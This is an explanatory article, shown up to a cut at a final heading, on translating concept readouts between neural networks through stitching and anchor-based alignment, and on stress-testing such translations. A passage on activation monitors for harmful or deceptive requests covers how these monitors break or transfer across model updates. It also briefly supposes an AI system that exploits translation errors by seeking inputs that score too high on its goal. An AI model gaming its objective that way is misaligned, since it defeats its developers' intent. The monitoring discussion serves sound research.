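# Testing translations of concepts between neural networks on shifted, rare and adversarial inputs

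## What is a translation between two networks, and what does a stress test ask of it?

A translation between two neural networks is a learned function that converts the internal state of one network into the internal space of another. Researchers use translations to compare networks and to apply a measuring tool built for one network to another. They learn each translation from a limited set of inputs, called the fitting data. A stress test checks whether the translation still works on inputs that are missing or rare in the fitting data, and on inputs chosen to break it.

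### Internal states and concept readouts

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, transforms it and passes the result on. For a given input x, such as a photograph or a sentence, the network's internal state at a particular layer is the list of numbers there. This state can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list. Cutting the network at that layer splits it into a first part that turns inputs into states and a second part that turns states into outputs.

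Researchers measure how strongly a concept is present in a state h with a concept readout, a function c that returns a score. The most common kind is a linear probe, which multiplies each number in h by a weight, adds up the results, and adds a constant a: c(h) = w·h + a. To build a probe for harmful requests, researchers collect states from harmful and harmless prompts, then adjust the weights until the scores separate the two groups.

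A readout fits only the network it came from, because two networks can hold the same information in different forms. *Translating between Latent Spaces*, a 2022 forum post, gives a toy example in which a red circle and a pair of blue circles move about in a row of ten cells. One model of this world stores the direction of the blue circles as a single number, the third in its state. The other stores a description of each cell, including the direction of any blue circle in it. A readout that looks up the third number is useless on the second model, even though that model also contains the direction.

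The post also shows that a concept can be translated without error if the network whose states need reading never gives two different inputs the same state, and if the two networks can be compared on every possible input. One can then work back from a state to the input that caused it, run the other network on that input, and apply the readout there. The post acknowledges that the first condition is strong. Ordinary networks discard information about their inputs, and nobody can run them on every possible input, so in practice a translation is a fitted approximation.

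### Stitching, and two ways to fit a translation

The source network supplies the state, and the concept readout belongs to the receiver network. (The source is also called the sender, and the pair are also called the front model and end model.) The source's state on input x is f_S(x), and the receiver's is f_R(x). The translation T is usually affine, meaning that it multiplies a state h by a matrix M and adds a constant shift b: T(h) = Mh + b. The same M and b apply at every position in the image in an image network, and to every token in a transformer, the usual architecture of language models.

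T is deliberately simple because a sufficiently powerful T could learn the task by itself, and its success would then be no evidence about the source network. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) checked for this by connecting an untrained, random source to a trained receiver. Performance dropped badly, especially at later layers, so the paper's simple T was not performing the task by itself.

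An affine T also makes probes easy to transfer. Applying a linear probe to the translated state gives w·(Mh + b) + a, which is a linear probe on the source's state h, with weights Mᵀw and constant w·b + a. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) moves probes between language models by this rule. It fits M and b on neutral text without concept labels, so the fit does not favour the concepts that the map will later have to preserve.

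Stitching means running the source up to the chosen layer, applying T, and finishing the computation in the receiver. If g_R stands for the receiver's remaining layers, the stitched network computes

g_R(T(f_S(x))).

There are two main ways to choose T, and Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, gave them the names that stuck. Task loss matching picks the T that makes the stitched network's answers right:

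minimise over T the average of L( g_R(T(f_S(x))), y ),

where y is the correct answer for x and L is a penalty for getting it wrong. Both half-networks stay frozen, and only T changes. A common variant puts the receiver's own output in place of y. Direct matching ignores answers and asks the translated state to land near the receiver's own state:

minimise over T the average of ‖ T(f_S(x)) − f_R(x) ‖.

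Direct matching needs no labels, and when T is affine, ordinary least squares solves for it in one step. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2024) computes T this way from as few as 100 images.

When Csiszárik and colleagues stitched pairs of identical image classifiers trained from different random weights, task loss matching recovered nearly all of the receiver's accuracy on one standard architecture, while with direct matching accuracy collapsed at several layers. In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) argue that task loss matching is too lenient, because T can exploit quirks in the receiver to get the right output. They consider direct matching too strict, because it penalises differences that the receiver's later layers would have ignored.

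### Where stitching came from

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, introduced stitching layers to test whether separately trained image networks capture the same visual information. They replaced the early layers of AlexNet, an image classifier with a 43% error rate on its benchmark, with those of other networks, and called the results "Franken-CNNs". Without a stitching layer to translate between the two networks, the error rose above 99%. With one, the first convolutional layer of a network trained on photographs of places worked as well as AlexNet's own. Replacing everything up to the fifth convolutional layer raised the error to 65%. These results suggested that early layers are interchangeable and that later ones are more specialised.

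The method attracted little attention until 2021, when two groups independently took it up. Bansal and colleagues defined the stitching penalty as the error of the stitched network minus the error of the intact receiver. They found small penalties even between networks trained by very different methods and concluded that good networks tend to learn similar internal representations, though later researchers dispute this.

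### Why anyone carries concepts across

This kind of comparison is the oldest use, and it extends beyond machine learning. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) surveys parallel work in neuroscience, where researchers map different people's brain recordings into a common space to find out what information the brains share.

A more practical motive is to avoid building every tool twice. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) applied a probe from a 70-million-parameter language model to translated states of a 160-million-parameter one. Without retraining, the probe came close to the accuracy of one made for the larger model. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) transferred a probe from a 1-billion-parameter model to a 70-billion-parameter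 one. The transferred probe scored 94.8 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, compared with 96.0 for a probe trained on the larger model. Transfer in the opposite direction was close to guessing, though even a probe trained on the smaller model scored only 68.2.

Updates to a single model raise the same problem. Companies increasingly attach activation monitors to deployed language models. These are small classifiers, often linear probes, that check the model's internal states for signs of harmful requests or deception. When the company fine-tunes the model, the internal states change but the monitor doesn't. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) examined 2,520 combinations of model, monitor, update, layer and random seed. Realigning the new states with the old ones, without any new labels, fixed all 111 cases in a targeted set that needed repair.

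The most ambitious use of a translation is to preserve an AI system's goal when its developers replace the underlying network. Suppose the system pursues a goal specification that scores outcomes in terms of the old network's internal concepts. To keep the goal, the developers would have to translate the new network's states into the old network's space and apply the old scoring there. Errors on unusual inputs could be worse here than in a monitor, because a system that acts on the scores may seek out inputs that score too high.

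### A running example and a disagreement score

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, give a simple example that we can reuse throughout. They took images of handwritten digits and gave each digit its own background colour, such as red for every 0 and green for every 1, so that shape and colour carried the same information about the digit. They then trained one network on digits with randomly coloured backgrounds, which forced it to rely on shape, and another on images where the colour determined the label and the digit was random, which forced it to rely on colour. Both networks classify over 98% of the original matched images correctly, so nobody could tell them apart from their scores on those images. Their answers differ only when the colour doesn't match the digit.

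Suppose the colour network is the source, the shape network is the receiver, and we fit T on matched images. A readout c scores, from 0 to 1, how strongly the receiver's state indicates the digit 1. Every green image in the fitting data is a 1, so T can succeed by mapping "green" states to the region where the receiver represents 1s. If both networks are then given a 0 on a green background, the source's state reflects the green and T maps it to that region, so c returns a value near 1. For the receiver's own state, which reflects the round shape, c returns a value near 0.

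The disagreement score measures this gap on a single input:

D(x) = | c(T(f_S(x))) − c(f_R(x)) |.

On matched images D is close to 0, and on the green 0 it is close to 1. D uses the receiver's own reading as the standard, so it measures whether the two readings agree, not whether they are correct. If the receiver mistakes a sloppy 7 for a 1 and the translated state gives the same wrong reading, D is still 0.

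For a linear readout, the gap D(x) is at most the length of the weight vector w times ‖T(f_S(x)) − f_R(x)‖, the distance that direct matching is meant to reduce. A close match on an input therefore guarantees a small D on that input. Task loss matching offers no such guarantee, since a translated state can produce the right final answer while lying far from the receiver's own. The guarantee from direct matching does not extend to inputs on which the distance has not been measured.

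### Shifted, rare and adversarially chosen inputs

The usual way to check a translation T is to fit it on part of the data and compute its average error on the rest. This detects a T that has merely memorised its fitting data. But the held-out data come from the same source, so any kind of input the source lacks is missing from both parts. A stress test replaces the average error with a different quantity, and there are three main kinds.

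Shifted inputs come from a different population, such as photographs from another camera, prompts in another language, or digits with reshuffled colours. A stress test on these inputs should estimate the average of D over the new population. An average over held-out inputs from the old population cannot reveal this if that population contains no such inputs. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives the example of a classifier that can sort pictures of stars and moons by shape, by the number of white pixels or by position. All three rules pass every test on images of the same kind, but the pixel-counting rule fails on a test set with objects of random size.

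More data of the same kind does not help. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers on up to 60,000 pictures of coloured digits in which ink colour always tracked whether the digit was large or small. The classifiers made no errors on held-out pictures. When the researchers recoloured one digit in a picture or swapped it for another, the classifiers disagreed with the shape-based label 26% of the time. They also prove that if the data never include the combinations that would separate two rules, no method that learns from those data alone can rule out this kind of error, however many examples it gets. The paper studied whole classifiers, but the argument applies unchanged to T, which is also a predictor fitted to data.

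Rare inputs occur in the original population, but seldom. The relevant quantity is the average of D within the rare group, which the overall average hides. If D is 1 on one input in 10,000 and 0 everywhere else, the overall average is 0.0001, which looks very good. A random test set of 10,000 inputs has about a 37% chance of containing no such input. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard remedy, stratified evaluation, which splits the test set into groups and reports the results for each one separately. It works only for groups that someone has thought to define. Including a modest number of exceptions in the training data can also reduce disagreement substantially. When Khanzadeh and colleagues gave one digit in ten a random colour, the disagreement on edited pictures fell to 3% with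 enough examples.

An adversary searches a fixed set of permitted inputs, such as all small alterations of a given photograph, for the one with the largest D. The average D puts almost no limit on the maximum, so a translation can do very well on held-out data and still fail badly on the worst inputs. D'Amour and colleagues analysed a simple type of network in which two random versions have nearly the same error on ordinary inputs. A small shift of the inputs, designed against one version, roughly tripled that version's error and barely affected the other's. If a source and a receiver had separate weak spots of this sort, an adversary could easily raise D by altering the input so that one network's state changes a lot and the other's hardly changes.

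## Why can a translation fit its data and still be wrong?

A translation can match the receiver perfectly on the fitting data and still be wrong elsewhere, because many translations may fit the same data equally well. In the coloured digits example, let s be the shape, with s = 1 for a 1 and s = −1 for a 0, and let k be the background colour, with k = 1 for green and k = −1 for red. Suppose the source network's state is the pair (s, k) and the receiver's concept is only s. In the fitting data, every 1 is on green and every 0 is on red, so s = k.

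A linear translation followed by a linear readout produces a score of the form as + bk, where s is shape and k is colour. On the fitting data s = k, so the score equals (a + b)s and matches the receiver exactly whenever a + b = 1. The weights (1, 0) use only shape, (0, 1) use only colour, and (5, −4) combine the two with opposite signs. All three have zero error on the fitting data and on any held-out data where s = k.

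The three readouts give different scores on a red 1, where s = 1 and k = −1. The score there is a − b, which equals 1 − 2b, while the receiver's own value is 1. The disagreement score D is therefore 2|b|, which is 0 for the shape readout, 2 for the colour readout and 8 for the strange one.

The fitting method determines which of these solutions we get. Csiszárik et al. and Balogh and Jelasity both use the pseudoinverse, a standard formula for least squares, for direct matching. When several solutions fit equally well, it gives the one with the smallest weights. Here that means minimising a² + b² subject to a + b = 1, which gives a = b = ½ and the score (s + k)/2. For a red 1 this score is 0, halfway between the values for the two digits.

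Choosing the smallest weights also makes the translation rely more on whichever feature the source stores on a larger scale, regardless of which feature the receiver uses. If the source's state is (s, 3k) instead, the solution becomes 0.1s + 0.9k, and a red 1 scores −0.8, close to the score for a 0.

### What more varied data can fix

Adding even one mismatched image (s ≠ k) to the fitting data removes the ambiguity in principle, because only a = 1 and b = 0 then fit exactly. In practice, many fits include a penalty on large weights, and a few mismatched images then barely change the result. With a penalty of 0.01(a² + b²) added to the mean squared error, a red 1 scores about 0.17 when one image in a thousand is mismatched and 0.95 when one in ten is.

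This works only because the source network's state in the example encodes the shape s. If the state contained only k, no translation could recover s. Mismatched images would reveal the failure through a large fitting error, but fixing it would require a different source network or layer.

The same argument applies to states of any size. Suppose there is a direction v in the source's state space along which the fitting states do not vary, so that v·h has the same value m for all of them. Take any vector u in the receiver's space and define

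T′(h) = T(h) + (v·h − m)u.

T and T′ agree on every input used for fitting, because the added term is zero there. On a new input where v·h = m + t, they differ by tu, and a readout with weights w gives scores that differ by t(w·u). Since u can be any vector, this difference can take any value. In the two-feature example, v is (1, −1), the direction in which shape and colour disagree. The smallest-weights solution gives v no weight, so the translated state does not change when an input moves in that direction.

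Real networks have many such directions if the fitting set is small. A thousand fitting states vary in at most 999 directions, so a state of 4,096 numbers has at least 3,097 directions in which the data don't constrain T. Collecting more states reduces that number, and a map applied at every token or image position gets many states from each input. But adding more matched images doesn't make the states vary along a direction like s − k.

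### Colours, noise and photographs stitched into unrelated networks

Smith and colleagues tested whether stitching accuracy can show that two networks rely on different information. They began with the coloured digits, fitting each stitch by task loss matching on images where colour and digit always matched. The shape network alone classified 97.8% of these images correctly. Replacing its early layers with those of the colour network raised accuracy to 99.9%, and stitches at later layers also scored above 97.8%, so the two networks are fully compatible by the usual standard.

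The colour network saw images with digits in them, so it might have passed on some shape information. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues trained a source on plain patches of colour and a receiver on greyscale digits, then fitted and tested the stitch on colour patches alone, which contained no shape information to pass on. Accuracy was 100% at every layer they tried, compared with 99.0% for the receiver on its own digits.

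We can calculate how the colour-for-shape stitch would perform once the colours stopped matching the digits. (The figures in this paragraph and the next are calculations, not results from the paper.) If the source's state carries colour and nothing about shape, and every test digit gets one of the ten colours at random, the stitched network's answer depends only on a colour unrelated to the digit, so it would be right about one time in ten. The shape network learned on randomly coloured digits, so it should still be right about 98% of the time.

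A single concept readout would look misleadingly better than this, and by a wide margin. For example, the translation now triggers the readout for the digit 1 on green images. That readout is wrong on green images that are not 1s (9% of all images) and on 1s that are not green (another 9%). It therefore agrees with the receiver on 82% of images, even though nine in ten of its detections are false and it misses nine in ten of the real 1s.

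In another experiment, Smith and colleagues cut a single digit classifier in two and stitched it back to itself, but shifted the labels by one, so that a picture of a 7 counted as an 8. The correct translation between a network and itself changes nothing. Task loss matching found a map that sent each digit's states to where the receiver represents the next digit. In the later layers, the stitched network was as accurate on the shifted labels as the original had been on the true ones. The map mistranslates every digit concept, even on the data used to fit it. Direct matching would have avoided this error, but not the one in the two-feature example, where every solution with a + b = 1 matches the receiver's state exactly.

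The researchers then moved to larger networks and ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Stylized ImageNet is a version in which local texture no longer indicates the class, so a network trained on it has to rely more on shape. The noise experiment replaced the source network with artificial states, scattered around one random point per class in the receiver's state space. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for stitches at different depths.

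| What goes into the receiver | Before block 1 | Before block 3 | Before block 5 | Before the last layer | Receiver alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered noise into ImageNet network | 4.77 | 96.59 | 100 | 100 | 76.13 |
| ImageNet network into birdsong network | 15.40 | 25.00 | 75.60 | 88.40 | 77.98 |
| ImageNet network into Stylized network | 58.39 | 61.53 | 70.43 | 74.34 | 60.18 |
| Stylized network into ImageNet network | 10.61 | 17.60 | 45.45 | 49.17 | 76.13 |

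The first row shows that the later layers of an ImageNet network can produce any desired answer from states that have nothing to do with photographs, provided a simple map can move each cluster of states to the right place. The scores of 100% for noise and 76.13% for photographs don't mean that noise is a better input, because well-separated clusters of noise are easier to sort than photographs. The birdsong network, which normally works on spectrograms (images of sound), sorted photographs from ten ImageNet classes into ten bird species more accurately than it sorts birdsong, but only when the stitch came just before the last layer.

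In the last row, stitching the Stylized network into the ImageNet network failed. Accuracy never got near the receiver's 76.13%, although the reverse direction worked from the third block on. Smith and colleagues suspect that this has little to do with shape and texture. The Stylized network gets only 56.18% of its own images right, so its states probably do not separate the classes well enough for any stitch to succeed. Whether the stitch counts as a failure also depends on the baseline. The ImageNet network alone gets 7.15% of the stylised images right, and by that standard the stitch succeeds at every layer.

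Their general explanation is clustering. If the source's states form one tight group per class, a simple map can send each group to the region that the receiver associates with the right label, whatever the groups were originally based on. To test this, they widened the clusters of noise going into a digit network. Accuracy fell from 99.7% to 96.0% as the radius doubled from 0.5 to 1. The drop fits the explanation but is small and comes from a single stitching point, so it is modest evidence about how real networks' states behave.

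Clustering also explains why Bansal and colleagues' check with an untrained source can fail. When Smith and colleagues fed plain colours through such a source, the stitched network reached 100% accuracy at every layer, because random layers do not destroy something as simple as a colour. A linear probe on an untrained network recovered the colour every time, but near the output it recovered the digit in greyscale images only 83% of the time. So low accuracy with an untrained source on one dataset is little evidence that accuracy would also be low on a dataset with an easier cue.

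Making the translation simpler doesn't help much either. A stitch from the colour network into the shape network still reached at least 99.9% accuracy with a penalty that pushed most of the stitch's weights towards zero. Stronger penalties often made this stitch fail, but they also damaged stitches from the colour network into itself.

### States that the receiver never normally has

The first problem comes from the source's side and the choice of inputs. Task loss matching adds a second problem on the receiver's side that can appear even on ordinary inputs.

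In an early warning of this problem, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023, *Model Stitching*) trained 16 small image classifiers of different depths and stitched every ordered pair at every combination of blocks. A layer from late in the source could replace almost any earlier layer in the receiver with high accuracy, even when the two were far apart. This surprised the researchers, who had expected each layer to be compatible with one or two layers at a similar depth in the other network. It is also hard to reconcile with the idea that early layers hold fine detail that later ones have lost.

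Hernandez and colleagues offered two explanations. The late layer may still contain everything the receiver needs, since only the class matters. Or the stitch may be "hacking" the receiver by producing states unlike any it normally has that still lead to the right answer. To decide between these, they measured how far the stitched states lay from the receiver's own, and compared the distances with those for stitches fitted by direct matching. The distances were usually larger under task loss matching, but not by the orders of magnitude they had predicted, and they left the question open.

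Balogh and Jelasity first checked whether each method rates a layer as more similar to itself than to any other layer in the same network. They tested ten convolutional networks and ten vision transformers. Direct matching passed every time, but task loss matching was right for only 64% of layers in the convolutional networks and 24% in the transformers. In the remaining cases, another layer served as a better replacement than the layer itself.

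They then trained a separate detector for each layer of the receiver to distinguish the states produced by ordinary photographs from those produced by unrelated images, and applied each detector to stitched states. The stitched states all came from ordinary photographs, so if a detector flagged them as abnormal, the stitch had to be the cause. Under task loss matching, the detectors could in most cases completely separate the stitched states from the receiver's own, even though the stitched networks mostly kept excellent accuracy. The exceptions were early layers stitched to themselves or to their counterparts. Some layers produced abnormal states even when stitched to themselves, although the fitting had started from the correct answer, a map that changes nothing.

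Task loss matching doesn't penalize a translation for producing abnormal states. If the receiver's later layers don't respond to some direction n, adding any multiple of n to the translated state leaves the answer and the loss unchanged, but it changes a concept readout with weights w unless w·n is zero. In one experiment, Csiszárik and colleagues stitched a network to itself and deliberately pushed the stitched states away from the originals while keeping the answers right. A standard similarity index, which is 1 for identical states, fell below 0.7 with essentially no loss of accuracy. For comparison, the index averaged 0.92 when they stitched separately trained networks of the same type in the normal way.

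This is a serious problem when translating concepts, because researchers fit a readout on the receiver's own states and have no evidence about what its score means on other kinds of states. Balogh and Jelasity did not test concept readouts, so how often the scores are wrong is an open question. Good accuracy in the stitched network does not rule out the problem, because their stitched networks had good accuracy too.

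Direct matching mostly avoided the problem. When the detectors flagged a stitched network's states as abnormal, its accuracy was also low, so the failure was visible. However, the experiments covered only image classifiers, and direct matching does not help separate features that always occur together in the fitting data. Athanasiadis and colleagues found that under direct matching, too, networks that rely on different cues can look alike in deep layers.

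### Was stitching ever meant to test this?

A defender of stitching can reply that these objections miss the point. Csiszárik and colleagues framed their method around whether one network can do its task using another network's states, which does not require the two networks' states to contain the same information. Bansal and colleagues count it as an advantage that stitching ignores irrelevant differences. If someone appended a thousand random numbers to a network's state, a stitch could discard them, whereas many similarity indices would show a large change.

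Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, made this defence precise. Write Z_S for the source's state, Z_R for the receiver's state and Y for the correct label. Suppose the receiver's remaining layers make the best possible use of Z_R, and the stitch may be any function at all. Then a perfect stitch exists exactly when

I(Y; Z_R | Z_S) = 0,

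which means that once the source's state is known, the receiver's state adds no further information about the label. They also prove a version for restricted families of stitches, such as affine maps.

The coloured digits satisfy this condition. On matched images the colour alone gives the label, so the shape adds nothing, and the theorem correctly predicts that the stitch will work. But the quantity in the condition depends on the population of inputs. When the colours are shuffled, colour carries no information about the digit, while shape still determines it. The quantity then rises from 0 to log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, which is all the information in a choice among ten digits, even though neither network has changed.

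Because the condition runs in only one direction, Almudévar and Ortega recommend stitching both ways. In 12,459 comparisons between layers of image classifiers, they often found one direction worked much better than the other. Stitching both ways is sensible, but it would not have distinguished the colour network from the shape network. Smith and colleagues also stitched the shape network into the colour network and got 100% on matched images, the same as the colour network alone. The two networks are interchangeable in both directions on matched images, but they would give different answers on about nine in ten images if the colours were random.

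The defence therefore holds for someone who wants to swap parts between networks and keep using them on the same kind of data. It does not support some stronger conclusions that researchers have drawn. Bansal and colleagues wrote that networks which stitch together at every layer have "essentially equivalent internal representations", and that networks with very different representations would fail the test. The colour and shape networks are a counterexample to the second claim. The first may well be true of the ordinary pairs they studied, but the counterexample shows that stitching accuracy alone cannot establish it.

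Bansal and colleagues also proposed that a source's states are at least as good as the receiver's own if the receiver performs at least as well with them. Smith and colleagues found a pair of networks for which this rule leads to a contradiction, because it implies that each network's states are better than the other's. Stitching a network trained on plain colours into the shape network raised accuracy on matched images from 97.8% to 99.9%, and stitching the shape network into the colour network raised it from 68.6% to 98.5%.

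The defence also protects only some concepts, even on the original population. Almudévar and Ortega prove that if two networks are interchangeable for a detailed task, they are interchangeable for any coarser task computable from its answers. For example, a stitch that preserves 100 classes of object also preserves the 20 broader categories they belong to. Their experiments supported this, with rare exceptions. So a readout for "even number" should be recoverable from a stitch that preserves all ten digits. But how far a digit slants cannot be worked out from its label, so fitting a stitch on labels does not ensure that the stitch preserves it.

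A stronger condition, that each network's state can be used to reconstruct the other's in full, does cover such concepts. Direct matching aims at this in one direction. In Almudévar and Ortega's experiments, good reconstruction nearly always came with good stitching accuracy, but good stitching accuracy often came with poor reconstruction. Even perfect reconstruction may not hold beyond the inputs on which it was measured. In the two-feature example, the score (s + k)/2 reconstructs the receiver's state without error until the first red 1 appears.

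## How do zero-shot stitching and latent space translation behave when the domain shifts?

Zero-shot stitching is stitching without training the combined network. It relies on anchors, which are inputs shown to both networks so that their internal spaces (often called latent spaces) can be aligned. Two image networks can use the same photographs as anchors, while an English and a Japanese network need pairs of sentences with the same meaning. A few hundred anchors are often enough, but because they are the only data used to fit the alignment, their source matters a great deal.

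### Describing an input by its similarity to anchors

Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, noticed that networks trained from different random weights tend to place inputs at similar angles to each other, even though the coordinates differ. They therefore replaced each state with its relative representation, a list of cosine similarities to the anchors a₁, …, aₘ:

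r(x) = ( cos(f(x), f(a₁)), …, cos(f(x), f(aₘ)) ), where cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

To stitch two networks, researchers run both on the anchors, train a classifier on the receiver's relative representations, and then feed it the source's relative representations with no further training.

Suppose each state has two numbers. The receiver represents two anchors as (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a new input as (0.6, 0.8). The source represents them rotated by a quarter turn, so its anchors are (0, 1) and (−1, 0) and the new input is (−0.8, 0.6). The raw states differ, but in both networks the new input's cosines with the two anchors are 0.6 and 0.8. Doubling every source state wouldn't change these cosines, but adding a constant would. For example, if the source adds 3 to the first number of every state, they become 0.998 and 0.965. Moschella and colleagues rely on the networks' own normalisation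 to keep states centred, and later methods subtract the mean of the anchors.

The main inconvenience is that the classifier must learn from relative representations. An existing probe for the receiver's ordinary states doesn't work on them.

### Direct translation, and two ways to get more out of the anchors

Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment*, removed that inconvenience by fitting a map from source to receiver on the anchors alone. This is direct matching with a very small fitting set. They compared an affine map, a linear map without the constant shift, and an orthogonal map, which can rotate or reflect states but not stretch them. The best orthogonal map solves a problem known as orthogonal Procrustes:

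minimise over M the sum over i of ‖ M f_S(aᵢ) − f_R(aᵢ) ‖², subject to MᵀM = I.

It has a closed-form solution. If K is the sum of the matrices f_R(aᵢ) f_S(aᵢ)ᵀ, with singular value decomposition K = UΣVᵀ, then M = UVᵀ. In the example above, this gives the map that sends (u, v) to (v, −u), which correctly turns (−0.8, 0.6) into (0.6, 0.8).

An orthogonal map worked much better than relative representations. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, image classifiers averaged 76% accuracy with their own encoders (the early part of the network). With another network's encoder, they averaged 71% using an orthogonal map and 30% using relative representations.

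A third method goes through relative representations and back out again. In *Latent Space Translation via Inverse Relative Projection*, Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues (2024) compute r(x) in the source and then solve for the receiver state that would have those similarities:

T(f_S(x)) = A_R⁺ r(x),

where the rows of A_R are the receiver's anchor states, scaled to length 1, and ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse. Each network needs only its own anchor states, so nobody has to have both networks at hand at once. The weak point is the inversion. If two anchors in a two-number space lie about six degrees apart, an error of 0.01 in one cosine can become an error of 0.1 in the recovered state. The researchers therefore discard anchors that are too similar to others, repeat this with different random starts, and average the results.

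Latent functional maps, from Fumero, Maiorca and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Functional Maps*, are designed for cases with very few anchors. For each network, the method links a few thousand sample states to their nearest neighbours, which gives a graph. It then computes the smoothest patterns over that graph, which are the first eigenvectors of

L = I − G^(−1/2) W G^(−1/2),

where W holds the strengths of the links and G is a diagonal matrix of each point's total link strength. Distances to each anchor, written as combinations of these patterns, form the columns of matrices F_S and F_R. The method looks for a small matrix C that minimises ‖C F_S − F_R‖² plus some penalties, and uses C to guess which other points in the two graphs correspond. Those guesses serve as extra anchors for an ordinary orthogonal map.

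### When the anchors cover only part of the space

Orthogonal and unconstrained maps can agree on the anchors and behave very differently away from them. Suppose the correct translation changes nothing, but the receiver's states are slightly noisy. The source's anchors are (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), and the receiver's are (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2), so the anchors lie almost entirely along the first axis. An unconstrained linear map fits them perfectly by doubling the second number. The best orthogonal map leaves both numbers alone and has an error of 0.1 on each anchor. On a new input at (0, 1), the orthogonal map is correct, but the linear map returns (0, 2), so noise of 0.1 in the receiver's anchors has led to an error of 1.

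This works because an orthogonal map preserves a state's length, so its error on any input is at most ‖f_S(x)‖ + ‖f_R(x)‖. An unconstrained map has no such limit. But the constraint is only an assumption about how the networks are related. If the receiver represented the second feature at twice the scale, the linear map would be right and the orthogonal one wrong.

The orthogonal constraint helps less when the anchors don't vary along some direction. If the anchors miss exactly one direction, the constraint determines how that direction is mapped, except for its sign. An input that should score t on a readout along that direction might score t or −t, so the disagreement D is either 0 or 2|t|. The pseudoinverse gives a score of 0, so D is |t|, which is a safer error. If the anchors miss several directions, the orthogonal map can rotate them arbitrarily among themselves without affecting the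 fit.

Relative representations don't preserve a direction that is missing from the anchors. With anchors at (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the inputs (0.6, 0.8, 2) and (0.6, 0.8, −2) have the same relative representation, roughly (0.27, 0.36), so no readout built on it can tell them apart. The third coordinate affects the representation only by shrinking both cosines.

In practice, the limit on an orthogonal map's error may not hold for the whole translation procedure, because features are also rescaled. The 2023 paper by Maiorca and colleagues divides each feature by its spread among the anchors before applying the map, then reverses this step using the receiver's spreads. If a feature has a spread of 0.01 among the anchors and a new input shifts it by 1, the rescaled value moves by 100. The rotation can then mix this change into receiver features with a much larger spread, and reversing the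 rescaling multiplies the change by that spread.

It is unclear how much this matters for real networks. In the 2023 experiments, orthogonal and affine maps performed about equally well (71% and 68% on CIFAR-100, 91% and 94% on handwritten digits), but the anchors were a uniform random sample. A fair test of extrapolation would deliberately exclude part of the space from the anchors.

### Networks trained on different domains

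"Domain shift" can mean that the two networks learned from different kinds of data, that the anchors differ in kind from the test inputs, or that the test inputs are unlike both the anchors and the networks' training data. Most published successes involve networks with different training data, and the anchors usually resemble the test inputs.

In their main example, Moschella and colleagues used separate language models for English, Spanish, French and Japanese. They trained a classifier to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews in English, then applied it to reviews in the other languages. The table gives F1 scores, which measure classification quality. Guessing would score about 50 here, and a perfect classifier would score 100.

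| Language of test reviews | Raw states, no translation | Anchors from translated reviews | Anchors from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 91.5 | 90.1 | 90.5 |
| Spanish | 43.7 | 82.8 | 78.5 |
| French | 54.4 | 78.5 | 70.4 |
| Japanese | 48.7 | 65.7 | 66.3 |

So networks not trained on each other's language can share a sentiment classifier, but with sizeable losses. Much of the loss came from the method. *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products* (Svendsen, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the task with different language models. An English classifier scored 68.6 on French reviews with random anchors and cosines, and 92.0 with the paper's improved method. A classifier trained on the French model's own states scored 93.8.

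Their method makes two changes. Each anchor is a learned weighted average of many paired examples, and the similarity measure becomes

s(x, a) = (f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(a) − μ),

where μ is the mean state, Σ is the covariance matrix of the states, and f(a) stands for the averaged anchor. Without the small adjustments that keep Σ⁻¹ numerically stable, this measure is unaffected by any invertible affine change to the space, including stretching. The gain isn't free, because the 300 anchors in the image experiments were mixtures of thousands of paired examples. Performance levelled off only at about 5,000 to 10,000 pairs.

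Similarity scores can also make a cross-lingual translation look better than it is. In the 2024 paper, Maiorca and colleagues translated Spanish, French and Japanese sentence states into an English model's space and got an average cosine of 0.97 with the English state for the same sentence. But states of different English sentences already averaged 0.93 with each other in that model. The translation closed more than half of the gap between 0.93 and a perfect score of 1, which is still a good result.

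In image experiments, differences in architecture seem to matter more than differences in domain. Moschella and colleagues took encoders trained on ImageNet and stitched them on CIFAR-100, using its 20 broad categories. None of the encoders had been trained on CIFAR-100. Mismatched pairs scored between 53 and 85. On ImageNet, where there was no shift, they scored between 31 and 62, presumably because 1,000 classes are harder to separate than 20. The worst CIFAR-100 pairs combined a convolutional network with a transformer. For one such pair, Svendsen and colleagues raised the score from 53.1 to 78.3, with a ceiling of 81.6.

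The widest domain gap that researchers have translated across is between text and images. The 2023 paper used news articles with accompanying photographs, and trained classifiers to predict the newspaper section from the photograph. When the text embeddings were translated with an orthogonal map fitted on 2,000 anchors, some of these classifiers did better on the text than on the photographs they were trained for. This is weak evidence that visual concepts carried over, because text makes the section easier to guess, and the success may come only from well-separated clusters, as in Smith and colleagues' noise experiment. Nobody checked whether a readout for a visual concept such as "outdoors" gave sensible answers on translated text.

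### Anchors from another domain

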